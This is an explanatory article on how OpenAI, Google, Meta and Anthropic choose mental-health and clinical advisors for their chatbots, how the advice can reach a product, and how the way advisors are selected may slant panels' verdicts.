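# How chatbot companies choose clinical advisors and whether their advice changes products

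## What do clinical advisors to chatbot companies do?

Clinical advisors to chatbot companies are mental health and medical experts whom the companies consult on their products. Some treat patients, and others do research, for instance on how social media affects teenagers. The companies make general-purpose assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. These aren't therapy services, but people bring them suicidal thoughts, delusions and worrying symptoms, and how the chatbot should reply is partly a clinical question.

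OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate is rough, and OpenAI warns that these conversations are hard to detect. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). At the same rate, 0.15% of 900 million would be about 1.35 million people a week.

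### Four roles

An expert council is a small standing panel that meets company staff and gives non-binding advice. OpenAI announced one in October 2025. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes regular check-ins with staff and recurring meetings on topics such as how a chatbot should behave in sensitive situations. This description suggests that members mostly see plans and occasionally a draft. The company's own example is parental controls, which let parents link their account to a teenager's and receive a notification if the teenager seems to be in acute distress. Before it announced the panel, OpenAI informally asked individual experts which controls it should build first and how it should notify parents. Advice is easy to follow at that stage because the controls have not been built yet.

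A clinician network is a much larger pool of practising clinicians who write, review and rate chatbot answers. OpenAI's Global Physician Network had nearly 300 physicians and psychologists in October 2025, and more than 170 of them had worked on mental health over the previous few months. For example, a psychiatrist might get a message from someone who believes that passing aircraft are stealing his thoughts, and write an ideal reply or rate several models' replies for safety.

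Clinicians in a network do some of this work while a model is in training and some shortly before release. When OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, it said that clinicians had tested 6,924 conversations beforehand, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional*. Clinicians also help to build evaluations, the fixed sets of test conversations on which developers score a model's answers. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presented the most recent one in September, which drew on more than 80 licensed mental health experts. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) says that developers of the best-known models normally have psychologists and psychiatrists rate answers and guide training.

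In a network, one clinician's rating is one of thousands, and the clinician may never learn how the company used it. Together, though, the ratings can influence the model more directly than a council's advice does, because no manager has to be persuaded to accept each one. The company still chooses which conversations the clinicians see and what to do with their ratings.

In-house clinicians are company employees. Megan Jones Bell, a clinical psychologist by training, joined Google as a clinical director in 2021 after advising it from outside, Fierce Healthcare reported at the time. Her team's remit covers AI research, model training, policy and product development for Gemini and several other products, according to a conference biography, eMHIC's *Megan Jones Bell*. A clinician in that position can see a product at every stage, from first plan to finished version. OpenAI has also hired clinicians.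 Landymore reported in *OpenAI Says It’s Hired a Forensic Psychiatrist* that the company had hired a full-time psychiatrist to help research how its products affect users' mental health. Sara Johansen, one of the first members of OpenAI's expert council, had become its head of mental health and well-being product policy by August 2026.

In-house clinicians are probably the most influential of the advisors described here, and the hardest to observe. *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) announced changes to Gemini in April 2026. Jones Bell, a clinician at Google, signed it with Laurie Richardson, the company's vice president for trust and safety. A clinician's name on a product announcement suggests real standing in the company, but the announcement doesn't indicate who made the final decision on the changes. In-house clinicians also speak for their employer.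 When Axios' *Study* (2026) reported on how chatbots respond to suicide risk, Jones Bell gave the statement defending Gemini.

Outside partner organisations supply a service or convene their own experts. ThroughLine, a startup in New Zealand, supplies a service to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It maintains a constantly checked network of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries, according to Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026). When a chatbot's software detects a possible crisis, it routes the user to ThroughLine, which finds a human-run service nearby. ThroughLine also gives advice. It worked with Anthropic on good practice for an empathetic crisis response, and its experts helped to draft OpenAI's help page *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*.

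This kind of partner knows the product best at the point where a user moves from the chatbot to a person, and it controls little beyond what it supplies. The helplines themselves have even less to do with the product. OpenAI tells users that helpline staff cannot see their ChatGPT conversations and cannot pass on product feedback. A counsellor may hear from a caller about a bad exchange with ChatGPT but has no way to report it to OpenAI through the helpline.

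Professional bodies are less directly involved. The International Association for Suicide Prevention is gathering clinicians, researchers and people who have lived with suicidal thoughts to advise Anthropic on Claude's training, design and testing. OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) describes a broader arrangement between those two organizations. Much of the planned work is guidance for parents, clinicians and school psychologists, which could be useful without changing ChatGPT's answers.

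### How a company changes what a chatbot does

Users notice a difference only if the advice changes one of a few parts of how the product is made or run. The most fundamental is post-training. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large amount of writing, and then, in post-training, it learns which kinds of answer its makers want. Anthropic describes one common technique, reinforcement learning, in which the model is rewarded for appropriate answers. Anthropic bases its definition of appropriate partly on people's feedback and partly on its own idea of Claude's character, with input from in-house experts on sensitive subjects. To define appropriate answers, OpenAI writes taxonomies, each a guide to the wanted and unwanted answers in one kind of sensitive conversation, such as those with signs of mania. A clinician network's ideal replies and ratings also belong to this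 stage.

Companies also write rules in plain language. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In October 2025 it made several points there more explicit, including that a model should respect users' real-world relationships and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be related to mental distress. Anthropic gives Claude a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the model receives before each conversation on Claude.ai, and it includes guidance on sensitive subjects. A company can rewrite a system prompt without retraining the model, which makes this one of the quicker ways to act on a clinician's suggestion.

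Filters and routing change how a chatbot product responds without changing the underlying model. A classifier is a small AI model that scans conversations as they happen. One on Claude.ai looks for signs of suicidal thinking and displays a banner with helplines. A router picks which model will answer. OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through the context at greater length before replying, whichever model the user had chosen. Routing can give distressed users better answers even when neither model has changed, so anyone crediting an improvement to clinicians' training work first has to rule out a change in routing.

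Clinical advisors also advise on the interface, meaning the buttons, notices and settings. Gemini's April 2026 update added a one-touch panel that lets a user in crisis call, text or chat with a hotline, and the option stays visible for the rest of the conversation. ChatGPT suggests breaks during long sessions. In February 2026 OpenAI said it was working with its council and its network on a trusted contact feature that lets an adult user name someone to be notified when the user may need support.

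Advisors may also weigh in on whether to launch a product or hold it back, but the company decides. In January 2026 OpenAI briefed its council on adult mode, its plan to let verified adults have erotic text conversations with ChatGPT. The members opposed it unanimously, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They argued that it could foster unhealthy emotional dependency and that minors would find a way in, but they had no power to veto it.

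When OpenAI introduced the council, it wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." That is fair, and welcome in that it makes it harder for the company to shift responsibility onto its experts when something goes wrong. It also leaves OpenAI to choose which questions the council gets, how early it gets them and whether to act on the answers. If staff ask the experts about the wording of a notification, the experts can improve it, but they may never get to discuss whether a notification is the right remedy.

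### Three grades of evidence

Outsiders can easily see a new button in an app, but they have much more trouble establishing why the company added it. Evidence about advisors' influence varies greatly in strength, so it helps to sort it into three grades.

The weakest evidence is company attribution, where the company says that advisors shaped a change. One example is OpenAI's account of ChatGPT's safety summaries, which are short notes on earlier conversations that help the model to recognise when a harmless-looking request is part of something dangerous. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) credits psychiatrists and psychologists with informing when the system should write such a note, how much earlier context may matter and for how long. This is specific for such an announcement. It also reports that safe responses in suicide and self-harm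 cases improved by 39% in OpenAI's internal tests across multiple conversations. That result is evidence that the update worked, at least on OpenAI's own measure, but it doesn't show what the clinicians recommended or whether the engineers would have built something different without them.

Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* reported that the council had already influenced the priorities for parental controls, but the information came from OpenAI's announcement, so the article does not raise the claim's evidence grade.

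The middle grade is documented influence, which means that records or independent reporting show what the advice was, when it was given and what decision it led to. The evidence could be meeting minutes, internal messages disclosed in a lawsuit, or a journalist's interviews with people who were present.

The strongest grade, demonstrated effect, requires a comparison showing that the product behaves differently because of the advice. An ordinary before-and-after test is not enough, because companies change many things between versions. In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published a test of this kind, which simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants released from May 2024 to July 2026. It found that newer models respond significantly better when the crisis is obvious. This is good independent evidence that chatbots changed, but the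 test was not designed to separate the clinicians' contribution from other possible causes, such as the companies' more capable models and the growing number of lawsuits against OpenAI over the same two years.

An invented case shows how the grades differ in practice. A company plans to alert parents when its software detects signs of distress in a teenager's chats. The draft alert reads, "Warning: self-harm content detected on your child's account." On 3 March, a psychologist on the company's expert council tells the product team that this will frighten parents into confronting their children. She asks for gentler wording, such as "Your child may be having a hard time", with advice on how to start a conversation. The company launches the alert in May with wording close to hers.

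If the only evidence is a blog post in which the company thanks its experts for shaping the tone, then only the company's word supports the claim that their advice changed the product. The post may well be true, but the change could also have come from lawyers who disliked the word "detected", or from parents who complained in a user test before the psychologist saw the draft.

Suppose a court case reveals the minutes of 3 March and a message of 10 March in which the product manager orders a rewrite and cites the advisor's objection. These records would document her influence, because the decision followed her advice and cited it, though the lawyers may also have had their own reasons. If the manager had ordered the same rewrite on 20 February, before the 3 March meeting, the company's account would be doubtful regardless of what the blog post said.

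To establish a demonstrated effect, the company would have to send the old alert to a randomly chosen half of the families and the new one to the other half, keeping everything else the same. It could then count how many parents in each group open the advice or switch the alerts off. If the groups differ, the wording caused the difference, and the minutes show whose wording it was. Parents might take the softer message for a routine notice and ignore it, which could embarrass the advisor. That would still be a demonstrated effect, because the grades measure how firmly the evidence ties a change to the advice, not whether the change was good.

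For a trained model, the equivalent would be to train two versions, one with the clinicians' answers and ratings and one without, and test both on the same conversations. Outsiders cannot easily do this for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because they would need the company's training data and a copy of the model from before it was trained on the clinicians' work.

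## How do companies recruit advisors, and whom have they chosen?

Company staff invite a few established researchers to join an expert council, often after consulting them privately for a while. The clinician networks that write and rate answers are much larger, and most of their members are unknown to the public. Staffing firms advertise some of this work as hourly jobs. The companies publish very little about either group's pay, confidentiality or length of service.

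### OpenAI's council

OpenAI says that it had informally consulted many of the council's members earlier in 2025, and that it widened its search when it made the council formal. It wanted more people from psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction (the study of how people use technology), and several who understood how to build technology for teenagers. It doesn't explain who ran the search, whether anyone could apply or how many people declined. Belanger (2025), in *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*, reported that council member Robert Ross, a public health expert, had previously advised OpenAI's nonprofit commission.

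OpenAI announced eight members on 14 October 2025. Its own page later changed, but Belanger and Digital Watch both recorded the original list.

| Member | Post and field | Clinical work in published biographies | On OpenAI's page in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Bickham | Research director at the Digital Wellness Lab, Boston Children's Hospital; young people's use of social media | None | Yes |
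| Mathilde Cerioli | Chief scientific officer of the nonprofit everyone.AI; how AI affects children's development | None | Yes |
| Munmun De Choudhury | Professor of computing at Georgia Tech; online technology and mental health | None | Yes |
| Tracy Dennis-Tiwary | Professor of psychology at Hunter College and co-founder of Arcade Therapeutics; digital games for mental health | None | Yes |
| Sara Johansen | Founder of Stanford's Digital Mental Health Clinic; technology in mental health care | Current clinical post | No |
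| David Mohr | Professor at Northwestern University; technology for preventing and treating depression and anxiety | None | Yes |
| Andrew Przybylski | Professor at Oxford; human behaviour and technology | None | No |
| Robert Ross | Former head of The California Endowment, a health foundation; public health | Pediatrician early in his career | Yes |

Going by these biographies, one of the eight had a clinical post when the council began. Even that count is a little generous, because Stanford HAI's *Sara Johansen* describes projects in research, education and product development, and a clinic she was setting up, but gives no indication of how much time she spent with patients. On the other hand, a psychology professor may well see a few patients a week without mentioning it in a short biography. Still, this is clearly a council of researchers. None of them specialises in suicide prevention,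 as the headline of Belanger's article pointed out.

The council's mix of members fits its main job, which is to help define what healthy use of AI looks like. In effect, this role lets researchers comment on OpenAI's plans. For clinical detail, the company relies more on a group within its physician network, whose clinicians can comment on the chatbot's answers. The group's work covers psychiatry, psychology, pediatrics and crisis intervention.

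By June 2026 the council's page listed six people, without Johansen and Przybylski. The page kept its original date, still called the members "this initial group", and didn't mention the change, so a new reader would naturally assume the six were the whole original council.

Johansen is probably absent because she was on OpenAI's staff by August, and an employee can hardly sit on a panel of outside advisors. This assumes she had taken the job, or at least agreed to take it, by June. Przybylski's absence is harder to explain. He may have resigned, served out a fixed term or asked OpenAI to remove his name, and nothing on the page indicates which. The shorter list is not evidence that either of them left in protest over adult mode, which the council had objected to in January. The change does affect the count above, because none of the six remaining biographies mentions current work with patients.

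OpenAI's announcement doesn't cover pay, confidentiality or length of service. Belanger wrote that OpenAI had "hired" the experts but mentioned no fee or contract, so this may just be loose wording. The terms matter because a member whose paid appointment the company can end at any time has a reason to be tactful, and a member who has signed a broad confidentiality agreement can't tell the public that the company ignored a warning. OpenAI's council members may work for free and have signed no such agreement, but outsiders have no way to know.

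OpenAI has published rules of this kind for other outsiders. In November 2026 it announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflicts of interest, publication and cooling-off periods, which usually limit how soon a person may move between an assessor and the company it assesses. Advisors need less independence than assessors, so the council may not need rules as strict. But one council member became a manager at OpenAI within ten months of the council's announcement, and cooling-off rules are meant to cover moves of that kind.

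### Clinicians who write and rate answers

OpenAI built its Global Physician Network for general health questions and later extended it to mental health. By September 2025 it had worked with these doctors for about a year on projects such as HealthBench, an evaluation of how well chatbots answer health questions. According to OpenAI, the network then had more than 250 physicians, over 90 of whom had contributed to research on mental health. The company said it was adding clinicians and researchers with expertise in eating disorders, substance use and adolescent health. The October count of more than 170 includes psychologists, but the September count of over 90 apparently doesn't.

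The same difference in counting makes the network look as if it later shrank. The October total of nearly 300 from OpenAI covered both physicians and psychologists. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported more than 260 physicians, in 60 countries and 26 medical specialties, but left out psychologists. The number of physicians alone went from more than 250 to more than 260 in nine months, which is slight growth if anything. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 260 are psychiatrists or how many psychologists work alongside them, which would be more useful to know.

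OpenAI mostly describes the network in totals like these. It has named the network's leader, Rebecca Soskin Hicks, a pediatrician and the subject of OpenAI's *How Dr. Rebecca Soskin Hicks is helping patients navigate care between visits* (2026). A few more names come from HealthBench. In January 2026 Becker's, a trade publisher for hospital managers, asked OpenAI about the 260 physicians who had helped develop ChatGPT Health, a product that can draw on users' medical records. A spokesperson replied that many of them had also worked on HealthBench. Becker's *The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI* then listed 13 doctors from the May 2025 HealthBench report who came from large American hospital groups, including Stanford, Mount Sinai, Mass General Brigham and UCSF.

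These 13 worked on HealthBench. Each probably worked on ChatGPT Health too, but the spokesperson said only that "many" did, so Becker's list isn't enough to confirm it for any one person. The list also gives the doctors' hospitals but not their specialties. Anyone trying to find out whether a psychiatrist had reviewed ChatGPT's answers to suicidal users would have to look up each doctor, and even then would learn about only a small part of the network.

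OpenAI's posts about the network describe the work in some detail but leave out how doctors join and what the company pays them. Physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 answers by June 2026. Divided equally among 260 people, that is about 2,700 answers each, or roughly 225 hours at an assumed five minutes per answer. Few doctors would give a company that much time for free, so OpenAI probably does pay them, even though the real division is surely uneven and doctors who have since left may have done some of the reviews.

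Mercor, a staffing firm that supplies AI developers with experts in fields from medicine to wine, gives some idea of how such work is usually arranged in the wider market. Applicants fill in a form and have an interview with an AI system, tailored to their field, and Mercor's staff review the result, Fortune (2026) reported. Mercor advertises an average rate of $86 an hour across all fields. In early 2026, Gold profiled one of its doctors, Alice Chiao, for CNN in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*. Chiao used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford and now grades and corrects chatbots' medical answers, drawing on cases from her own career. She took the work because she expects people to turn to AI for medical information and wants it to be accurate and safe. Gold also reports that some of Mercor's experts earn hundreds of dollars an hour and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all use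 large numbers of people for this kind of training.

In 2026, Mercor advertised a job very similar to the work that OpenAI's network does. The *Child & Adolescent Mental Health Clinical Advisor (AI Safety Benchmark Project)* role would pay psychiatrists, psychologists and researchers $80 to $150 an hour, for 10 to 15 hours a week, to help build an evaluation of how companion chatbots respond to adolescents with mental health problems. They would write fictional cases, work on the scoring criteria and judge a sample of chatbot conversations. Applicants need a doctorate or an equivalent qualification and experience with children or adolescents, but that experience can come from research, so someone who has never treated a teenager could qualify.

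The title "clinical advisor" makes this job sound grander than it is. The person hired is an independent contractor whose project may end early, "depending on needs and performance". A council member can ask to discuss a decision with the people who made it, but a contractor on these terms is separated from those people by at least one firm. The advertisement's only mention of confidentiality is an assurance that the work won't give contractors access to anyone's confidential information. It doesn't specify whether they may talk publicly about what they saw.

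Mercor identifies the client only as a leading AI research organisation, so these rates don't show what OpenAI pays its own network, or even whether OpenAI uses Mercor for mental health work. A second Mercor advertisement, *Psychiatry Expert (Train AI Models Part Time!)*, seeks psychiatrists for an unnamed "leading AI lab" and lists pay of up to $180 a year, presumably a mistake for an hourly rate. Together the two advertisements show that AI developers buy psychiatric judgement through intermediaries. A psychiatrist may therefore apply to help train or test a chatbot without knowing which one.

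### Informal contacts and professional bodies

Companies also meet experts without appointing them. At OpenAI's online event *AI in Clinical Mental Health*, Declan Grabb, a psychiatrist on the company's safety team, led a discussion with six outside mental health researchers from institutions including Stanford, UCSF and Mass General Brigham. Such events let staff hear researchers' concerns and meet people they might consult later. The programme does not show that OpenAI later recruited any of the six.

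Some advisors later join the company. Jones Bell, Google's clinical director, and Johansen at OpenAI both began as outside advisors, so each company could see how they worked before offering them a job. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that an advisory role can also serve as a trial for a job. An advisor who hopes to be hired may find it harder to criticise the company, though there is no sign that either of these two held back criticism.

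Anthropic chose the International Association for Suicide Prevention and has partly left recruitment to it. The association seems to have a large say in which individuals advise on Claude. OpenAI's work with the American Psychological Association could work similarly if that association picks the psychologists.

### Meta and Google

Meta introduced its AI Wellbeing Expert Council in April 2026 to advise on AI products for teenagers. The company drew many of the members from its existing panels. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* lists three: Suicide and Self-Harm Advisors, Youth Advisors and Body Image Experts. Meta then added specialists in responsible and ethical AI, whose affiliations include the National Council for Suicide Prevention and the universities of Michigan, Texas and Southern California. The council meets regularly with Meta's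 teams to hear about new AI products and give feedback.

Meta's announcement lists its council members' affiliations but not their names or how many there are. The affiliations are of little use for vetting members, because "the University of Michigan" could mean a child psychiatrist or a computer scientist. Without names, journalists can't look up members' research funding or ask whether they treat patients, and nobody outside would notice if a member left. OpenAI didn't explain why two names disappeared from its page, but the public could see the change.

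Google is much more open about its advisory panel. Its *Consumer Health Advisory Panel* names twelve members, with biographies long enough to be useful. Steven Lin is a practising family physician, and Steven Steinhubl still works as a cardiologist. Michael Grandner, a licensed clinical psychologist, directs a sleep clinic. At least two members, and probably three, therefore treat patients. The others include a professor of psychiatry who studies sleep, several researchers on exercise and behaviour, a former chief technology officer of the US health department and a biomedical scientist with a popular podcast.

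Google's panel looks more clinical than OpenAI's council by profession, but it has a different job. Google set it up to advise on consumer health products, including personalised health insights from generative AI, and most of the examples concern Fitbit and other wearable devices. The page groups the members under personal health, wearable sensing and health AI, physical activity, and sleep. How Gemini should answer a suicidal teenager would fall outside all of those areas. Jones Bell is more relevant to Gemini's crisis responses because her team works on the model directly.

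| Group | How members came in | Professions | Names | Members who treat patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's council | Informal consultation, then a wider search | Mostly researchers in psychology and technology | Eight at first, six in June 2026 | Perhaps one at first; none evident in June 2026 |
| OpenAI's network | Unknown | Physicians in 26 specialties, plus psychologists | Its leader; some physicians through HealthBench | Unknown, though the members have practised in 60 countries |
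| Meta's council | Three existing panels, plus new members | Advisors on self-harm, youth and body image; AI ethics specialists | None, only some affiliations | Unknown |
| Google's panel | Unknown | Physicians, sleep and exercise researchers, health technology specialists | All twelve | At least two |

The companies' descriptions of these four groups have one gap in common. Each leaves out pay, confidentiality and length of service.

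### Did lawsuits and inquiries prompt the panels?

Belanger's article opens with the lawsuit that accused ChatGPT of acting as a teenager's "suicide coach", and says OpenAI has been scrambling to make its chatbot safer ever since. The dates make this plausible. On 26 August 2025, the Raine family, whose teenage son had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California for wrongful death, product liability and negligence (*OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, Bloomberg Government, 2025). In September, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, opened an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions. OpenAI announced its council on 14 October, seven weeks after the Raines sued.

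But OpenAI was planning the council before any of this. By 5 August, at least three weeks before the Raine filing, it had written that it was setting up an advisory group, and it named the same three fields it later gave for the council: youth development, mental health and human-computer interaction (OpenAI, 2025). In the same post, OpenAI credited more than 90 physicians with helping to write criteria for judging long conversations. So the filing can't be why OpenAI began to assemble a council or brought physicians into its mental health work.

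The lawsuit could still have affected how quickly OpenAI set up the group and how much it said about it publicly. On the day of the filing, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* mentioned the advisory group in much the same words the company had used in early August. A week later, on 2 September, the group had a name and a mission, and OpenAI promised to share more about it as part of a 120-day plan of safety work. The members had their first joint session with staff in early October, and OpenAI published their names the following week. This timeline is roughly what one would expect if the lawsuit had hurried OpenAI along, but it would look much the same if the company had started recruiting in the summer and finished in the autumn.

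People were already worried about chatbots and teenage suicide by early August, so that date doesn't show that OpenAI acted free of outside pressure either. Belanger notes that Cerioli had discussed the earliest reported case on a podcast in 2024. OpenAI may have wanted good advice, expected to need a defence, or both.

The dates of OpenAI's invitations would help show whether the lawsuit influenced its choice of members. If most of the eight had agreed to serve by July, the lawsuit could have had little influence. If OpenAI had approached half of them in September, it would be reasonable to ask whether its lawyers or communications staff helped choose them. OpenAI says it consulted people informally and then searched more widely, but it doesn't say when the wider search began, so its account is consistent with either timeline.

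Meta's council is even harder to date. Meta announced it about seven months after the Federal Trade Commission opened its inquiry, but many of its members came from three existing panels, and the council had advised on a feature for parents before the announcement. OpenAI had also used some of its experts before it announced them. Companies may therefore start taking advice months before they announce it. Google's page is undated. It mentions a recent feature of the Pixel Watch 3, which suggests late 2024 or 2025, but that range is too wide to show whether the panel came before or after the Raine lawsuit.

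## How does the way advisors are chosen shape the advice?

A panel of honest, competent experts can still give a company slanted advice if experts with certain views were more likely than others to end up on it. This slant is called a selection effect, and it comes from whom the company invited, who accepted and who stayed. Staff may cause it by accident if they start their search among researchers they already know.

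Outsiders know who joined OpenAI's council but not whom the company passed over or who declined, so the evidence about most stages of the selection is indirect.

### Whom the company thinks of

OpenAI presented its advisors as having "decades of experience studying how technology affects our emotions, motivation, and mental health". A search for people with that experience finds researchers who publish about technology, but tends to miss a psychologist who has treated people after suicide attempts for twenty years and has never written about chatbots.

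This way of choosing advisors also tends to miss people who have been suicidal themselves. One council member, De Choudhury, has studied what people in distress write about chatbots. *Benefits and Harms of Large Language Models in Digital Mental Health* (De Choudhury, Pendse and Kumar, 2023) opens with a paraphrased social media post by someone who vented to ChatGPT and felt mocked when it told them to get help. Reading such posts is useful, but the people who wrote them can't respond when a product manager explains a plan. Other organisers do invite people with this experience. The primer *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) was produced alongside a workshop that brought them together with AI labs and practitioners, and Anthropic's partner, the International Association for Suicide Prevention, is also recruiting them.

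The best-known complaint about OpenAI's council was that it had no suicide-prevention specialist, as Belanger pointed out in Ars Technica in October 2025. More than forty experts had called the month before for people with experience in the field to be involved, according to ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* (2025). If the month is right, they asked before OpenAI published its list on 14 October, so the company could have taken the request into account, though it may already have sent its invitations.

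According to ICT&health, OpenAI replied that it also works with others, including its physician network and policymakers. The reply is partly reasonable, since the network does include people who work on crisis intervention. But they deal mostly with the chatbot's answers, and some of what suicide-prevention specialists want falls outside those answers.

The Jed Foundation's *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* includes requests that such a specialist might have raised. The foundation, which has worked for more than two decades to prevent suicide among teenagers and young adults, wants chatbots to refuse information about suicide methods even in role play, and to walk a young person through a safety plan during the conversation. It also asks for a caring message 24 to 72 hours later, modelled on follow-up contacts that have reduced suicide attempts. A council member who knew the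 research could suggest such a message, but a clinician who rates single answers would have little opportunity to do so.

None of this proves that a specialist would have changed a decision. The eight members did have some knowledge of the subject among them, because De Choudhury and her colleagues treat crisis response as one of the main uses of language models in mental health. The strongest form of the criticism is that the council lacked depth, with nobody who worked mainly on the risk that had brought OpenAI to court.

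A company that looks for well-known researchers may end up with people who already have ties to the technology industry. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, taken their money or collaborated with their employees. But authors with three or more of these articles were likely to have such a tie, and those with six or more almost always did.

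The top tenth of authors also accounted for 79% of the ties, counting each year of funding or collaboration with each firm. The study doesn't show whether fame attracts the firms or the firms' data and money help make people famous. Either way, a company that chooses leading names is likely to choose people with such ties. The study doesn't cover AI developers' advisors, so it is a reason to check the council members' ties but not evidence of what those ties are.

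### Invitations and refusals

Staff may think of an expert but decide not to invite them because they criticize the company harshly. For example, an opinion article in Psychiatric Times (2025) calls OpenAI's conduct "unconscionable", dismisses its safety measures as public relations and argues that a safe chatbot would be less engaging and therefore less profitable. Few managers would enjoy meeting such a critic every month. The company's lawyers might also object to anyone who could later testify for a family suing it, though there is no evidence that OpenAI's lawyers did.

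The article then presents guidance from Ursula Whiteside, a clinical psychologist with decades of research and practice in suicide prevention. Nothing indicates that OpenAI approached or avoided her. But she is the kind of specialist the council lacked, and in November 2025 she was sharing her ideas about ChatGPT with one of the company's harshest critics. A company that avoids its critics may also lose contact with the experts who talk to them.

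Members' earlier writings offer a rough check on whether OpenAI invited enthusiasts. A paper by De Choudhury and colleagues is especially useful because it appeared two years before the council. They see benefits in chatbots for people who need care, because chatbots are available around the clock, more than half of US counties have no psychiatrist, and some people may feel less stigma using a chatbot than seeing a therapist. But they doubt that a chatbot can build the trust that therapy depends on. They cite a chatbot that the National Eating Disorder Association had to shut down in 2023 after it gave users dieting advice.

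Cerioli, who also publishes as Neugnot-Cerioli, has a similar view on teenagers. In *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026), she sees a "real opportunity" in supportive tools, above all for teenagers who are socially anxious, isolated or without a trusted adult, but she is wary of chatbots that simulate intimacy or approve of everything. She argues that teenagers learn to get on with others partly through disagreement, embarrassment and rejection, and that an endlessly agreeable companion deprives them of that practice. She also notes that more relational chatbots appeal most to teenagers with poorer relationships and more stress, so a company that rewards frequent use could end up drawing in the most vulnerable. She published this while on the council, so membership evidently didn't stop her from criticising a design that could be good for business.

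Neither member seems to promote chatbot companionship. Still, Neugnot-Cerioli assumes that teenagers will relate to chatbots socially whatever developers intend, and asks which designs make this safer. The Jed Foundation, by contrast, wants companies not to offer emotionally responsive chatbots to anyone under 18. Two of eight members are too few to judge the whole council, but if the others hold similar views, it has many members who would change the product and perhaps none who would withdraw it from minors.

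Some of the people OpenAI invited may have declined. An expert who thinks that a company should not offer companionship to teenagers may not want to help it do so more safely. Others may worry that the company will use their name to deflect criticism, or may refuse to sign a confidentiality agreement because they want to publish. A clinician with a full list of patients may have no time, in which case the panel loses a skill rather than a point of view. The companies publish neither their terms nor the number of refusals, so how often this happens is unknown.

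### What a slanted panel's verdict is worth

A hypothetical example can show how much refusals might matter. Suppose a company invites 200 experts to advise on a new feature, and exactly half of them favour it. If 60% of supporters and 20% of opponents accept, 60 supporters and 20 opponents are available, so 75% of the pool are supporters. If the company then fills eight seats at random from those 80 people, supporters will hold a majority about nine times in ten.

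So the panel was very likely from the start to approve the feature, even though the experts as a whole were evenly split. Anyone who hears that "our expert panel supports this feature" learns very little about what experts think.

Opposition from the same panel is more informative. Suppose that 80 of 100 experts favour a sound feature and only 20 favour an unsound one. At the same acceptance rates as before, a panel on the sound feature would have 48 supporters and 4 opponents, while a panel on the unsound feature would have 12 supporters and 16 opponents.

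| Invented example | Sound feature | Unsound feature | What the opinion is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any expert approves | 80% | 20% | 4 to 1 that the feature is sound |
| A panel member approves | 92% | 43% | About 2 to 1 that it is sound |
| Any expert objects | 20% | 80% | 4 to 1 that it is unsound |
| A panel member objects | 8% | 57% | About 7 to 1 that it is unsound |

The last column assumes that the two kinds of feature were equally likely to begin with. Selection roughly halves the value of a member's approval and nearly doubles the value of an objection. Similarly, a restaurant recommendation from the owner's brother is weak evidence that the food is good, but his warning about a dish is a strong reason to avoid it.

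A panel's unanimous objection is weaker evidence than the same number of independent objections. If eight members objected and each had formed an opinion alone, multiplying the odds would give about nine million to one that the feature was unsound. No panel's vote deserves that much confidence, because the members have heard the same briefing from the same staff and talked it over, and one confident speaker may have persuaded the rest. In the extreme case, seven members defer to one colleague, and the vote is no stronger evidence than her objection alone, about seven to one. A real panel falls somewhere in between. Outsiders could better estimate where if members wrote down their opinions before the discussion.

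The example also assumes that the people who join are those who favour the feature. That may not be true of the council, which unanimously opposed adult mode, according to The Decoder. OpenAI had looked for experts on young people and technology, who may worry more than other experts about minors accessing erotic content. If so, selection made opposition more likely, and the council's unanimity is weaker evidence of what experts in general think than the table would suggest. It is still evidence against the idea that OpenAI had packed the council with people who would agree to anything.

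### Who stays, and what the company asks them

Departures can tilt a panel further. Critics probably leave sooner than contented members do, because an advisor whose objections the company keeps ignoring has less reason to attend the next meeting. If a panel has six supporters and two opponents and one opponent resigns, the supporters' share rises from 75% to 86%.

OpenAI's council offers no clear example of this. Nobody has explained publicly why Przybylski is no longer listed, and Johansen took a job inside the company, where her clinical skills may have more influence.

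Members who stay may also become less critical. According to *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*, professional status and intellectual commitments can put a person's judgement at risk, as can money. An unpaid council member may therefore still have something to lose, because the position brings meetings with people who build a product used by hundreds of millions. A member might, without noticing, soften a criticism to keep that position.

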